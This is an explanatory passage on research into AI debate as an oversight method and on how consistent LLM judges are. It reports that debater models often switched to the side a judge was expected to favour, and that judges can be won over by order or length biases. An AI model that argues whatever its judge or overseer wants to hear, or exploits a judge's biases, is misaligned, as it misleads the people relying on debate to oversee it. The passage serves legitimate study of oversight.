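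In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four models debated 145 contested questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a somewhat weaker model as judge. The researchers had first asked each model for its own view several times, and had discarded questions on which any model's answers were inconsistent when the question was reworded. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed.

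A simple explanation for this result is that the judge shared many of the debaters' views. In 78% to 86% of repeated trials, it chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing. Models trained on similar text may well have similar moral opinions, so a sincere debater would often have been arguing for the side the judge already favored. When another model compared individual arguments without being told what the debaters believed, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. So the judge's preference for sincere debaters is not clearly encouraging for debate, which depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

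When the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who would disagree with it, the model often switched to the side the judge was likely to prefer. On a factual question, an opponent might then defeat the model by producing a decisive fact, but a moral question may have no such fact, in which case debate may reward the debater who best guesses the judge's opinion. The judge also favoured whichever debater spoke second when the two took turns.

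Researchers can check a judge for consistency even when they don't know the right answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked models to compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order and asked again. When the two answers were similar in quality, the most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts 25% of the time. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so at least one verdict in eight was a mistake. People did no better, conflicting on 33% of such pairs when different people judged the two orders.

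Having several copies of a model debate before giving a verdict made the verdicts less consistent on six of eight measures, while combining the verdicts of different models usually made them slightly more consistent. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, yet a persuader could win it over just by writing more.
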